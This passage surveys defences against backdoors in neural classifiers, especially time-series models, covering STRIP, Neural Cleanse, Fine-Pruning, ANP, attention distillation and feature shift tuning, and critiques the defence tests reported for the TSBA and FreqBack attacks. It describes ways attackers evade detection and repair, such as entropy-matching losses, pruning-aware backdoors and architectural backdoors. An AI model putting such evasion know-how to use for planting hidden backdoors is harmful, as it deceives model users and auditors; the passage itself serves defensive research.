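STRIP checks inputs one at a time while the model is in use. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming image with N clean images drawn at random and pass the blends through the network. For each blend they compute the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and log₂ K when it gives all K classes the same probability. STRIP averages it over the N blends and rejects the input if the average is too low. Blending a clean image with others should confuse the network, but a strong trigger should keep the output fixed on the target class.

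The defender sets the threshold using only clean inputs. For handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues measured a mean entropy of 0.196 with a standard deviation of 0.074, and a threshold of 0.026 rejected 1% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, at the same false-rejection rate, STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered images for each of two fixed triggers.

Gao and colleagues justify STRIP by the variety of labels that a clean image receives across its blends, but their formula averages the network's uncertainty, or entropy, on each individual blend. If the network assigns half of the blends to one class and half to another, with complete certainty each time, the average entropy is zero and STRIP rejects a clean input. An overconfident network trained on a few dozen series could behave like this.

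For a time series, an equal blend of a triggered series x + g(x) with a clean series r is

½x + ½r + ½g(x)

Blending halves the trigger, so a typical TSBA trigger shrinks from about 2% of the signal's amplitude to 1%, while r is added at half its full size. Whether the weakened trigger still activates the backdoor depends on how strongly the network has learned it. Gao and colleagues found that making the trigger faint was not enough to defeat STRIP. It missed only 0.1% of inputs with a small trigger at 90% transparency, and it made no errors when the trigger was a cartoon image spread over the whole picture at 70% transparency. But when Qi and colleagues tested their own whole-image trigger at 80% transparency, STRIP caught only 14.3% of the triggered inputs while rejecting 10% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than rejecting inputs at random. Their network had learned the trigger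 from only 150 images and had an ASR of 89%, compared with almost 100% in Gao and colleagues' test, which may explain much of the difference.

A sample-specific trigger may also escape STRIP because blending leaves it mismatched to the series that carries it. The generator computed g(x) for x and would have produced a different trigger for the blend. If the backdoor responds only to matching triggers, the blends behave like those of a clean series and STRIP lets the input through. If the network has learned some feature common to all the triggers, half of g(x) may still be enough to activate the backdoor. Gao and colleagues limit their claims to triggers that work on any input, and concede that STRIP appears ineffective when a trigger works only on certain source classes. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP to other kinds of data but keeps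 the assumption of one trigger for all inputs.

Clean inputs are also harder to judge in time series. Most beats in ECG5000 are normal, and blending two normal beats whose peaks line up gives something close to another normal beat. The network's prediction then has low entropy even without a trigger. To avoid rejecting many normal beats, the defender has to lower the entropy threshold, which lets more triggered beats pass. Blending each beat only with beats from other classes would reduce this problem. Having few classes also narrows the range of possible entropy, which has a maximum of 1 bit with two classes and 3.3 bits with ten.

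An attacker who supplies the model can train it to pass a test based on entropy. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), two extra loss terms made the entropies of clean and triggered images nearly identical, while the triggers still worked in 95.2% of cases.

### Neural Cleanse and trigger inversion

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) uses a small set of clean samples to look for a backdoor in a trained model. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign all samples to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

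The search uses a pattern Δ and a mask m. Written for a time series with steps i, the altered series is

x′_i = (1 − m_i) · x_i + m_i · Δ_i

Where m_i = 0 the series stays as it was, and where m_i = 1 the pattern replaces it completely. Gradient descent adjusts m and Δ to minimise

loss(f(x′), target) + λ · Σ|m_i|

averaged over the clean samples. The first term rewards a change that works, and the second keeps the mask small. A recent image version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) sets λ to 0.02, adds a small penalty for ragged masks and runs 300 steps per class.

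This measure of size suits compact triggers. In a heartbeat of 140 steps, a burst that replaces seven steps has a mask size of 7. A faint pattern that makes up 10% of the signal at every step has a mask size of 14, although it may be far harder to see. In Qi and colleagues' tests, repair with Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.7% but left that of the faint whole-image trigger at 87.5%. It also reduced the ASR of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2%, although that attack was designed to evade defences based on internal representations and none of them had stopped it.

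The search can also go wrong on models and classes without a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect "trigger" for an unpoisoned class. For the class "airplane", the pattern looked like an aeroplane. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Isolate Trigger* that, on face images, the search tended to rebuild the target person's face. In a time series, the equivalent would be a short segment that distinguishes the class, such as a normal peak pasted over an abnormal one, so clean classes may also need only small masks.

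### Why Neural Cleanse can't flag a two-class model

Neural Cleanse compares the smallest mask with the others by means of an anomaly index. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives it as

index = |smallest − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The constant 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. An index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

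Let a two-class model have mask sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is (a + b)/2, and both sizes lie (b − a)/2 away from it. MAD is therefore also (b − a)/2, and

index = [(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

With two classes, the mask sizes cancel out of the index, so sizes of 1 and 100 give the same value as sizes of 49 and 50, and neither pair reaches the threshold of 2. (If the two sizes are equal, the index is undefined.) The standard index therefore couldn't have detected any backdoor on the eight two-class datasets in Jiang and colleagues' tests, whether the trigger was fixed or generated. A defender would have to compare the two mask sizes directly, preferably with those from models known to be clean.

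With only three classes, the index can detect a backdoor, but unreliably. If the mask sizes are 10, 50 and 55, their distances from the median are 40, 0 and 5, so MAD is 5 and the index is 5.4. If the largest size is 80 instead of 55, MAD rises to 30 and the index falls to 0.9, although the suspicious class still has a mask size of 10. Sizes of 45, 50 and 51 give an index of 3.4, which would be a false alarm in most clean models. The index needs enough clean classes to estimate how much mask sizes normally vary.

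Neural Cleanse also needs most classes to be clean. Wang and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Gao and colleagues cite a limit of 36.9% infected labels from the Neural Cleanse tests on one face dataset. With random target labels, as in the main tests of FreqBack, every class is a target, so no clean class is left for comparison.

The index can be misleading even with ten classes and one target. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a lower index for a backdoored CIFAR-10 model (0.81) than for a clean one (1.32).

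### Looking for a trigger that works

Wang and colleagues argue for inversion on the grounds that if one trigger sends every input to the target class, the smallest change that does so can't be larger than that trigger. A generated trigger g(x) gives no such bound, because it needs to work only on x. Their definition of a backdoor excludes such triggers, since it requires one trigger that works on arbitrary inputs. They class a modification that works on only one image as an adversarial attack.

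A shared pattern may still exist. TSBA's loss does not penalise the classifier for responding to a trigger made for a different series, so a trigger computed for one heartbeat may well work on many. Testers could check this by adding each trigger to all the other series and measuring ASR. A high ASR would mean that there is a shared pattern for Neural Cleanse to find, even if its mask-and-pattern form describes that pattern awkwardly.

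A defender doesn't need to find the attacker's own trigger. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) defines a successful recovery as any change that sends a large enough share of inputs to the target class. It cites research from the same year in which patterns unlike the planted trigger activated the same backdoor. It also describes two attacks from 2024 that hinder such searches. GRASP makes inversion by gradient descent harder without much weakening the backdoor, and BELT trains the network to respond to the planted trigger but mostly ignore similar patterns. If a time-series attacker trained a generator and classifier in this way, triggers made for one series would probably stop working on others, and a search for a shared pattern would be much less likely to succeed.

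Hwang and Seok also show that how well candidate triggers work doesn't determine how hard it is to find a working one. Their defender sees only the predicted label and knows that the model is one of H possible models, each with its own working trigger. They construct two families of models in which every candidate has the same ASR and the labels have the same overall frequencies. With H = 48, the defender needs at most 5 predictions in one family and 15 in the other. If the defender learns only whether each prediction was the target class, both families require 47. The labels of a two-class model never provide more information than that, so two-class models are the worst case for detection here too. The construction is artificial, and a victim who has the model can use gradients, which carry far more information than labels.

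One response to sample-specific triggers is to search for a separate change for each input. However, this search can also find adversarial perturbations in clean models. Chathoth and Lee's generator, for instance, succeeded against unmodified classifiers. If every class is easy to reach this way, the search cannot identify which one a backdoor targets.

Isolate Trigger is designed to avoid this problem. For each clean image, Sun and colleagues train a generator to move the image out of its own class, without specifying a target class, and record which class it reaches and in how many steps. If the model has a backdoor, images from some class should reach another class unusually quickly. To avoid reconstructing ordinary class features, the method compares the suspect model with one trained only on the defender's clean data and searches only the parts of the image where the two differ most.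 Sun and colleagues report that none of six attacks evaded it, including a sample-specific attack and one with a sine wave as its trigger. They tested it on digits, faces and traffic signs. On a two-class time series, every change of label leads to the other class, so the defender could use only the number of steps to detect a backdoor.

Instead of using trained triggers, an attacker who supplies the model may build the backdoor into the network's structure, for example as an extra branch that is active only for certain inputs. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) concludes that trigger inversion rarely works against such backdoors, and that they can survive complete retraining on clean data.

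## Defences that repair a finished model

A victim who can't find the trigger can still try to destroy the backdoor. Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation and Feature Shift Tuning all change a suspect model's weights using only clean data, so none requires the trigger to be the same in every input. But they assume the network can lose whatever makes the trigger work and still classify clean data well.

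### Fine-Pruning

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one output channel. A network usually has more channels than its task needs, and training on poisoned data can use the spare ones to recognise the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, remove these channels in four steps:

1. Run clean validation data through the model and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
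2. Remove the channels one by one, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy (CA) after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, such as four percentage points.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network, which means training it a little further on clean data.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three fixed triggers: a pair of sunglasses for face recognition, a noise pattern for spoken digits and a sticky note on traffic signs. Pruning alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for digits and from 98% to 35% for signs. The backdoors failed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels.

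Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor but left an attack success rate of 44% for digits and 92% for signs. Gradient descent changes a channel's weights only if some of the training data activates that channel, so fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor channel unchanged if that data doesn't activate it. Pruning and fine-tuning together reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces, 2% for digits and 29% for signs.

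All three models were convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues say they can't be sure that the defence works on recurrent networks, which have no convolutional layer to prune.

### When a trigger shares channels with the clean task

Suppose a heartbeat classifier has four channels, c₁ to c₄, in its last layer and computes the score c₁ − c₂ + c₃ + c₄. It labels a beat "normal" if the score is positive and "abnormal" if it is negative. Channel c₁ responds mainly to normal beats and c₂ mainly to abnormal ones. The attacker wants the classifier to label abnormal beats "normal".

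| Channel | Clean normal beat | Clean abnormal beat | Abnormal beat, trigger with its own channel | Abnormal beat, trigger sharing channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| c₂ | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| c₃ | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| c₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 3 | −3 | 3 | 1 |

Both triggers work because each gives an abnormal beat a positive score. The defender removes c₃ and c₄ first because clean beats never activate them. This removes the backdoor if the trigger has its own channel, since the triggered beat's score falls from 3 to −3 and the clean scores don't change.

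If the trigger uses the same channels as clean beats, removing c₃ and c₄ changes nothing. Removing c₂ as well gives every beat a positive score, so the model calls them all normal, while removing c₁ instead makes it call them all abnormal. If half the beats are normal, either removal cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. The defender therefore keeps both channels, and the backdoor survives.

Liu and colleagues designed a backdoor to survive pruning. Their attacker trains a clean model, prunes the channels that clean inputs barely activate, and trains the backdoor into the smaller network. The attacker then restores the pruned channels with lower biases, so that they stay inactive and the defender prunes them first. When they tested this attack on face recognition, pruning didn't lower the attack success rate until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

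Fine-tuning is more likely to work here because clean data activates the shared channels. It completely removed the pruning-aware face backdoor, but it lowered the digit backdoor's ASR only from 78% to 52%. Pruning the decoys before fine-tuning lowered the digit backdoor's ASR to 0%.

The heartbeat example shows why fine-tuning is unreliable. Changing the weight of c₂ from −1 to −1.6 would give the triggered beat a score of −0.2 and still classify both clean beats correctly. But doubling the weights of c₁ and c₂ also lowers the loss on clean beats, and it doubles the triggered beat's score. Training on clean data does not particularly favour the first change over the second. If the trigger moved c₁ and c₂ to 4 and 1, the values of a normal beat, no change to the final weights could separate the triggered beat from a normal one, and a repair would have to change the earlier layers.

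### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for channels that are sensitive to small changes in their weights. They scaled the weights and biases of image classifiers up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored models made more errors than a clean model under changes of the same size. Most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger.

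Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives each of the network's n channels a mask m between 0 and 1, a relative change δ to its weights w and a relative change ξ to its bias b. With L for the loss on clean data, it solves

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ of { α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) }

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the parameters of each channel by that channel's factor. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second lowers the masks of channels where a small change could do a lot of damage. The number α balances the two terms, and ε limits the size of the changes.

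All masks start at 1. Each round takes one gradient step to find harmful changes δ and ξ, then adjusts the masks to reduce the whole expression. After 2,000 rounds, ANP removes the channels whose masks are below 0.2. It doesn't fine-tune the network.

ANP also removes channels, so a trigger that shares all its channels with the clean task should defeat it too. But ANP searches every layer, whereas Fine-Pruning searches only the last convolutional one, and a trigger that shares channels with the clean task in late layers may use separate ones in earlier layers. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang reduced ASR from almost 100% to 0.4% by removing two channels from the second convolutional layer. Removing 150 units from a later, fully connected layer left an ASR of 4.4% and cut CA from 99.3% to 92.5%.

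The result also depends on the settings. If the search for harmful changes is too strong, ordinary channels look sensitive as well. With ε = 0.4, increasing the gradient steps per round from one to ten raised the remaining ASR of a fixed whole-image trigger from 0.5% to 31.3%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this ASR, so Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor in a test model and using it to choose the settings.

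### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, use a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model to guide the repair of the original:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on clean data. This copy is the teacher, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. Take the original backdoored model as the student.
3. Train the student on the same clean data to classify correctly and to match the teacher's pattern of activity in several layers.

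To describe that pattern, Li and colleagues square the output of every channel at each position and add up the squares. For a time series, the result would be a curve showing at which time steps a layer is most active. If A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's curves for one layer, the student minimises

classification loss + β · Σ over layers of ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

Dividing each curve by its norm, ‖A‖, means that only its shape matters. The method assumes that fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor in the teacher and that the student can learn this improvement from clean data.

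In tests on six image attacks, with 5% of the training data available as clean examples, average ASR fell from 99.0% to 7.2% and CA from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left ASR at 37.4%. Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. For practical use, they recommend raising β until CA drops too far.

Li and colleagues suggest that the sum over channels lets backdoor channels learn even when clean data doesn't activate them. This explanation can hold only for channels that clean data activates at least weakly, because the derivative of F² is 2F, which is zero when the channel's output F is zero.

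If fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in the teacher, the student may keep it too. The defender can avoid this by training a teacher from scratch on the clean data, but that teacher is less accurate. For one fixed trigger, the student's accuracy was 74.5% with a teacher trained from scratch and 81.2% with a fine-tuned one.

### Feature Shift Tuning

Fine-tuning works better when more of the training data was poisoned. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, retrained only the final layer, or head, of backdoored image classifiers. This brought ASR below 5% when at least 10% of the training images carried a trigger. At poison rates of 0.5% and 1%, it did not lower ASR, which averaged 89.9% before the repair and 90.9% after.

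The models' internal representations suggest why. With a fixed trigger blended into 10% of the images, the triggered images formed a group of their own, which a new head could learn to separate. At 1%, they lay among the clean images of the target class. The earlier layers then have to change as well, and Feature Shift Tuning (FST) forces them to do so. It replaces the head with random weights and trains the whole network on clean data to minimise

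classification loss + α · ⟨w, w_old⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

Here w is the new head and w_old is the backdoored one. Their inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones, so minimising the second term pushes the new head away from the old one. The limit on the length of w stops training from lowering this term indefinitely just by making the weights larger.

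In the heartbeat example, the old weights of c₁ and c₂ are (1, −1), and the head furthest from them is (−1, 1). To stay accurate with that head, the earlier layers would have to make normal beats activate c₂ and abnormal beats activate c₁. A trigger designed for the old channels might then stop working. But if the earlier layers only swapped the two channels, the trigger's effects would swap too, and the backdoor would survive. FST therefore relies on retraining to change the features more thoroughly than a swap would.

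Min and colleagues also tested a simpler version, in which they gave the network a random head, froze that head and trained only the earlier layers. At the two low poison rates, average ASR fell to 15.1%, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. CA was 2.9 points lower than in the backdoored models. They report that FST gives similar protection with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### Whether generated triggers leave anything to remove

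Jiang and colleagues report that Fine-Pruning and ANP lowered TSBA's attack success rate by less than ten percentage points. They infer from this that the triggers are "deeply mixed into the clean signals" in the network's representations and are therefore hard to remove, but they don't measure the representations.

TSBA's training is likely to partly mix the backdoor with the clean task. After the warm start on clean series, the generator's first triggers must use features that already point to the target class. Later rounds strengthen the classifier's response to them. The backdoor and the clean task could therefore share channels, even though the attacker never planned for pruning. FreqBack's bias towards frequencies that already disturb the model may have a similar effect.

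On the other hand, every successful trigger must move the representation towards the target class, whatever it looks like. Let φ(x) be the representation of a series x just before the head, and let w_y and w_t be the head's weights for the true class y and the target class t. The clean series scores higher for y and the triggered series x′ scores higher for t. Subtracting one comparison from the other cancels the biases and gives

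(w_t − w_y) · (φ(x′) − φ(x)) > 0

Different triggers thus share an effect, at least for series from the same class. A small change to the signal moves the representation far enough to change the label. A repair could try to make the network less responsive to such changes.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that such a repair will work. The direction w_t − w_y also separates clean series of the two classes, so the defender can't simply delete it. In the shared-channel example, this direction is the difference between c₁ and c₂, and the whole classification depends on it. A trigger that would also fool a clean model, like those of Chathoth and Lee, exploits a weakness that predates the backdoor.

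Tests on images show that a repair can remove some generated triggers. Wu and Wang tested the input-aware backdoor attack (IAB), which trains a generator and a classifier together, as TSBA does. According to Jiang and colleagues, IAB also forces each trigger to work only on the input it was generated for, whereas TSBA does not. The table compares IAB with the fixed Blend trigger. Before repair, the ASR was 98.5% for IAB and 100% for Blend, and the IAB model had a CA of 93.9%.

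| Repair | Clean images | ASR, IAB (generated) | ASR, Blend (fixed) | CA, IAB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | 4.7% | 0.9% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 500 | 1.0% | 47.2% | 88.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 50 | 1.2% | 100.0% | 88.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 5,000 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 85.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | 500 | 20.7% | 65.4% | 91.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | 50 | 30.8% | 99.95% | 90.7% |
| ANP | 5,000 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 93.4% |
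| ANP | 500 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 92.6% |
| ANP | 50 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning on 500 or 50 clean images removed the generated triggers much more easily than the fixed pattern. Similarly, Min and colleagues found that retraining the head was enough to stop the sample-specific attack ISSBA at a poison rate of 10%, the rate TSBA uses. If TSBA does resist repair, using a different trigger for each series is not enough to explain why. The explanation could be the small datasets, the defence settings or triggers that also work on clean models.

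### How much clean data a repair needs

These defences use clean data to identify which parts of the network the ordinary task needs and to keep the model accurate while its weights change. ANP needs relatively little clean data because it adjusts only one mask per channel, or 4,810 masks in a network with 11 million weights. But with 50 clean images, its average CA over six attacks still fell from 94.0% to 87.5%. Neural Attention Distillation left an average ASR of 35.9% with only 1% of the training data. Min and colleagues report that FST still works with 50 images.

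Fifty examples are few for an image dataset, but some time-series training sets have fewer. BirdChicken and ShapeletSim have 20 training series each in the UCR archive's split, and KickvsPunch has 16. Li and colleagues assume 5% of clean data, which for BirdChicken would be a single series. A victim in the supplied-model setting can collect clean data elsewhere. But with 50 clean series for such a task, the victim could train a new model on more data than the original training set held, and wouldn't need the suspect one.

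With 20 clean series, one extra error lowers measured accuracy by five points. That exceeds the four-point limit in Fine-Pruning, so a single borderline series could determine when pruning stops. The defender may also remove channels that the model needs. If 5% of ordinary series contain some unusual but harmless pattern, a random sample of 20 will include none of them 36% of the time. A channel that responds only to this pattern then looks unused, and removing it does not lower the measured accuracy.

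In the poisoned-data setting, if 10% of a large training set carries triggers, a random sample of 20 series has only a 12% chance of containing no triggers, and a sample of 50 has only a 0.5% chance. Fine-tuning on a sample that does contain triggers would teach the model the backdoor again. A victim who still has the training data might do better with a defence that acts during training, such as Anti-Backdoor Learning.

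### Whether the backdoor returns

A low ASR after repair shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may still retain much of what it learned about the trigger. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that repaired models quickly relearned their backdoors when further fine-tuning included a very small number of poisoned samples. It also describes an attack that reactivates a backdoor using only queries to the repaired model.

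The paper attributes this to repairs that leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model, along a path in weight space it calls the backdoor-connected path. It proposes Path-Aware Minimization, which makes extra updates to move the model further from the backdoored one along this path.

Testers could check for the problem by fine-tuning a repaired model and a never-attacked model on the same few triggered series. If ASR rises faster in the repaired model, the repair has left part of the backdoor in place. An incomplete repair matters most in the poisoned-data setting, where a victim who regularly updates the model with new series from the same source could restore the backdoor without noticing.

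## Tests run by the designers of attacks

The claim that generated triggers survive existing defences comes mainly from two papers by designers of such attacks. Jiang and colleagues tested their attack, TSBA, against Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP). Huang and colleagues tested TSBA and their own attack, FreqBack, against Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and Feature Shift Tuning (FST). The two groups disagree about how well TSBA survives. The abstract of *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*, which introduces TimeTrojan, mentions no defence tests, and Huang and colleagues left TimeTrojan out of their Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning tests.

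### TSBA against three defences

Jiang and colleagues used one setting of each defence for all 13 datasets. With Neural Cleanse, they searched for a trigger and then trained the model further to remove the trigger's effect, a step called unlearning. With Fine-Pruning, they removed 30% of the neurons and fine-tuned the rest. They ran ANP with ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2. The paper doesn't give the amount of clean data used for any of the three defences.

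The published results are changes in clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR). Adding the changes in ASR to the rates before the defence gives these averages over the 13 datasets:

| Trigger | ASR before | After Neural Cleanse | After Fine-Pruning | After ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern at the start | 52.2% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Fixed pattern over peaks | 54.5% | 1.4% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
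| Mains hum | 74.5% | 41.4% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| TSBA, supplied model | 99.2% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 92.3% |
| TSBA, poisoned data | 82.2% | 79.1% | 77.2% | 74.5% |

No defence lowered TSBA's ASR by more than 9.1 points on any dataset, while the short fixed patterns lost nearly all of theirs.

The hum is the most useful comparison for TSBA in the poisoned-data setting. Both triggers cover the whole series, both attacks poison 10% of the training data, and their ASRs before the defence are eight points apart. Fine-Pruning and ANP nearly eliminated the hum's ASR but barely affected TSBA's, so the length of the trigger can't explain why TSBA survived them. It may partly explain the result for Neural Cleanse, which removed less than half of the hum's ASR. Jiang and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse has trouble with triggers that cover the whole input.

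If TSBA's triggers also fool clean networks, that would explain why three repairs that work in different ways each changed its ASR by only a few points.

### Checks on the TSBA figures

According to the caption of the defence results, all the models were fully convolutional networks (FCNs). But Jiang and colleagues calculated the changes from their main results, which cover a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a residual network and a recurrent network, and no FCN. Only the TCN's main results are consistent with the changes. On BirdChicken, for example, Neural Cleanse lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the pattern at the start by 52 points. The TCN's ASR in the main results was exactly 52%, and the other two networks' ASRs were lower.

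The label "TCN" may be a mistake. *Time Series Backdoor Attack*, the code released with the paper, contains an FCN and a residual network but no TCN. A wrong label wouldn't explain the results on ElectricDevices, though. The fixed pattern started with an ASR of 47.1% there, and Fine-Pruning and ANP reportedly lowered it by 47.2 and 47.7 points, which would put it below zero.

Two of the paper's summary statements don't match its own figures. Jiang and colleagues write that all the simple triggers ended with ASRs below 10%, but the hum kept between 28.0% and 54.2% under Neural Cleanse. They also write that TSBA's ASR stayed above 80%. This is true in the supplied-model setting, where the lowest rate after any defence was 88.3%. In the poisoned-data setting, however, ANP left ASR below 80% on ten of the 13 datasets. On UWave, it fell from 72.5% to 64.4%. (Four of the ten were below 80% before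 any defence.)

Some of the results make fixed patterns look slightly easier to defend against than they should. On PowerCons, which has two classes and 360 series, Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR of the pattern over peaks from 62.0% to 0%, and the repaired model had a CA of 76.4%, or about 85 errors. If the pattern no longer had any effect, the ASR could be zero only if all of those errors were on series from the target class. Jiang and colleagues may have excluded ordinary errors from ASR without mentioning it, or the repair may have trained the model to avoid the target class when the pattern is present.

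The Neural Cleanse experiments also test only whether unlearning removes TSBA, not whether the defence would have detected it. Jiang and colleagues report no index values and no count of flagged models. The standard index can't flag a two-class model, yet unlearning removed the short fixed patterns on all eight two-class datasets, so they must have chosen the class to repair in some other way, perhaps by using their knowledge of the target.

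On the smallest datasets, the paper reports changes smaller than one series could cause. KickvsPunch has 26 series, so each accounts for at least 3.8 percentage points, but all 15 changes in CA on that dataset are smaller than this, as are two of the three changes in TSBA's ASR in the supplied-model setting. The starting ASR of 98.4% is also odd, since one failure among 26 series would give 96.2%. Averaging over repeated runs could explain these figures, but the paper mentions only ten-fold cross-validation, and the released code sets the number of runs to one.

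The code also builds the trigger differently. The published algorithm adds a change to each value of the series, whereas the code multiplies each value by a number between 0.9 and 1.1. If the defence tests used the code's version, Neural Cleanse was at a further disadvantage, because its mask can replace part of a value with a fixed pattern. It can therefore shrink all values in proportion by mixing in zeros, but it can't enlarge them in proportion. The code's instructions give commands for training clean models and running the attacks but none for the defences, which makes the defence results hard to reproduce.

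### Neural Cleanse against TSBA and FreqBack

Huang and colleagues tested detection, using one target class for all triggered series. They ran Neural Cleanse only on datasets with more than three classes, because its index is unreliable with three or fewer. The results cover 15 models per attack, with five networks on each of three datasets (Epilepsy, RacketSports and UWave).

Neural Cleanse identified the correct target for four of the 15 TSBA models, the wrong target for one, and no target for the other ten. For the FreqBack models, it identified the correct target for three, the wrong target for three, and no target for nine. On UWave, it detected none of the TSBA models.

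These detection rates are low even though Huang and colleagues made detection easier. They found triggers on time series hard to reconstruct, so they lowered the threshold for the anomaly index from 2 to 0.8 and required a reconstructed trigger to work on only 90% of series. With four classes, an index threshold of 0.8 is very permissive. Suppose that the mask sizes are 10, 20, 30 and 40, with no outlier at all. The median is 25, the distances from it are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and their median (MAD) is 10. The index is then

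15 / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 1.01

and Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor. Since almost any set of four mask sizes would pass, most of the missed models probably failed at the earlier step, where the search has to find a pattern that works on 90% of series.

When the search identified a class for a TSBA model, it was right in four cases out of five, compared with one in four for a random choice among four classes. TSBA's triggers may therefore share a pattern in some networks, even though each series gets its own trigger. The evidence would be stronger if Huang and colleagues had also tested the lowered threshold on clean models, because a method that flags nearly every model is of little use to a victim.

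Unlearning had very uneven effects on the seven models whose target Neural Cleanse had found:

| Attack | Dataset | Network | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA | Epilepsy | BiRNN | 85.5% | 85.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TSBA | Epilepsy | LSTM | 80.0% | 78.2% | 97.6% | 54.8% |
| TSBA | Epilepsy | TCN | 89.1% | 56.4% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| TSBA | RacketSports | LSTM | 80.3% | 80.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
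| FreqBack | RacketSports | BiRNN | 88.5% | 80.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FreqBack | RacketSports | CNN | 78.7% | 73.8% | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| FreqBack | UWave | LSTM | 62.5% | 64.8% | 91.6% | 68.7% |

In the two LSTMs, the defence cut TSBA's ASR by about 40 points and hardly changed CA. The repair was partial, but Jiang and colleagues report reductions of at most 5.4 points for the same defence. The ASR of zero on Epilepsy is less impressive because the TCN went from classifying 49 of the 55 test series correctly to 31. A model that never predicted the target label would also have an ASR of zero, and it would misclassify the 13 test series that belong to the target class.

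### A defender who knows about FreqBack

Huang and colleagues also tested what they call an adaptive defence, a version of Neural Cleanse that has some knowledge of their attack. They added a term to its search that draws the reconstructed trigger towards the model's frequency heatmap, which shows the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive.

The change raised the number of correctly identified targets from three to ten of the 15 FreqBack models. It worked on all five networks for UWave and four of five for RacketSports, but on only one for Epilepsy. Unlearning was less successful. ASR stayed above 90% in five of the ten models and fell below 50% in four:

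| Dataset | Network | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RacketSports | LSTM | 83.6% | 77.1% | 100.0% | 42.2% |
| UWave | LSTM | 62.5% | 54.6% | 91.6% | 41.0% |
| UWave | DynamicConv | 77.3% | 61.4% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| UWave | TCN | 87.5% | 31.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that FreqBack remains robust even when the defender knows how it works. This is fair for removal, since every large reduction in ASR also lowered CA by at least six points, but too strong for the defence as a whole. In the supplied-model setting, a victim who finds the target class can refuse the model without repairing it. Adding one term to the search more than tripled the number of models for which the target class could be found, though the term's value again depends on how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model.

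### Fine-Pruning at the same rate, with a different result

Huang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons, the same share as Jiang and colleagues. In the recurrent and self-attention networks, they removed individual weights instead, because the original method doesn't suit the structure of these networks. They then fine-tuned each network for ten epochs (passes through the training set). The table gives their results with one target class, averaged over five networks.

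| Dataset | TSBA, CA before → after | TSBA, ASR before → after | FreqBack, CA before → after | FreqBack, ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
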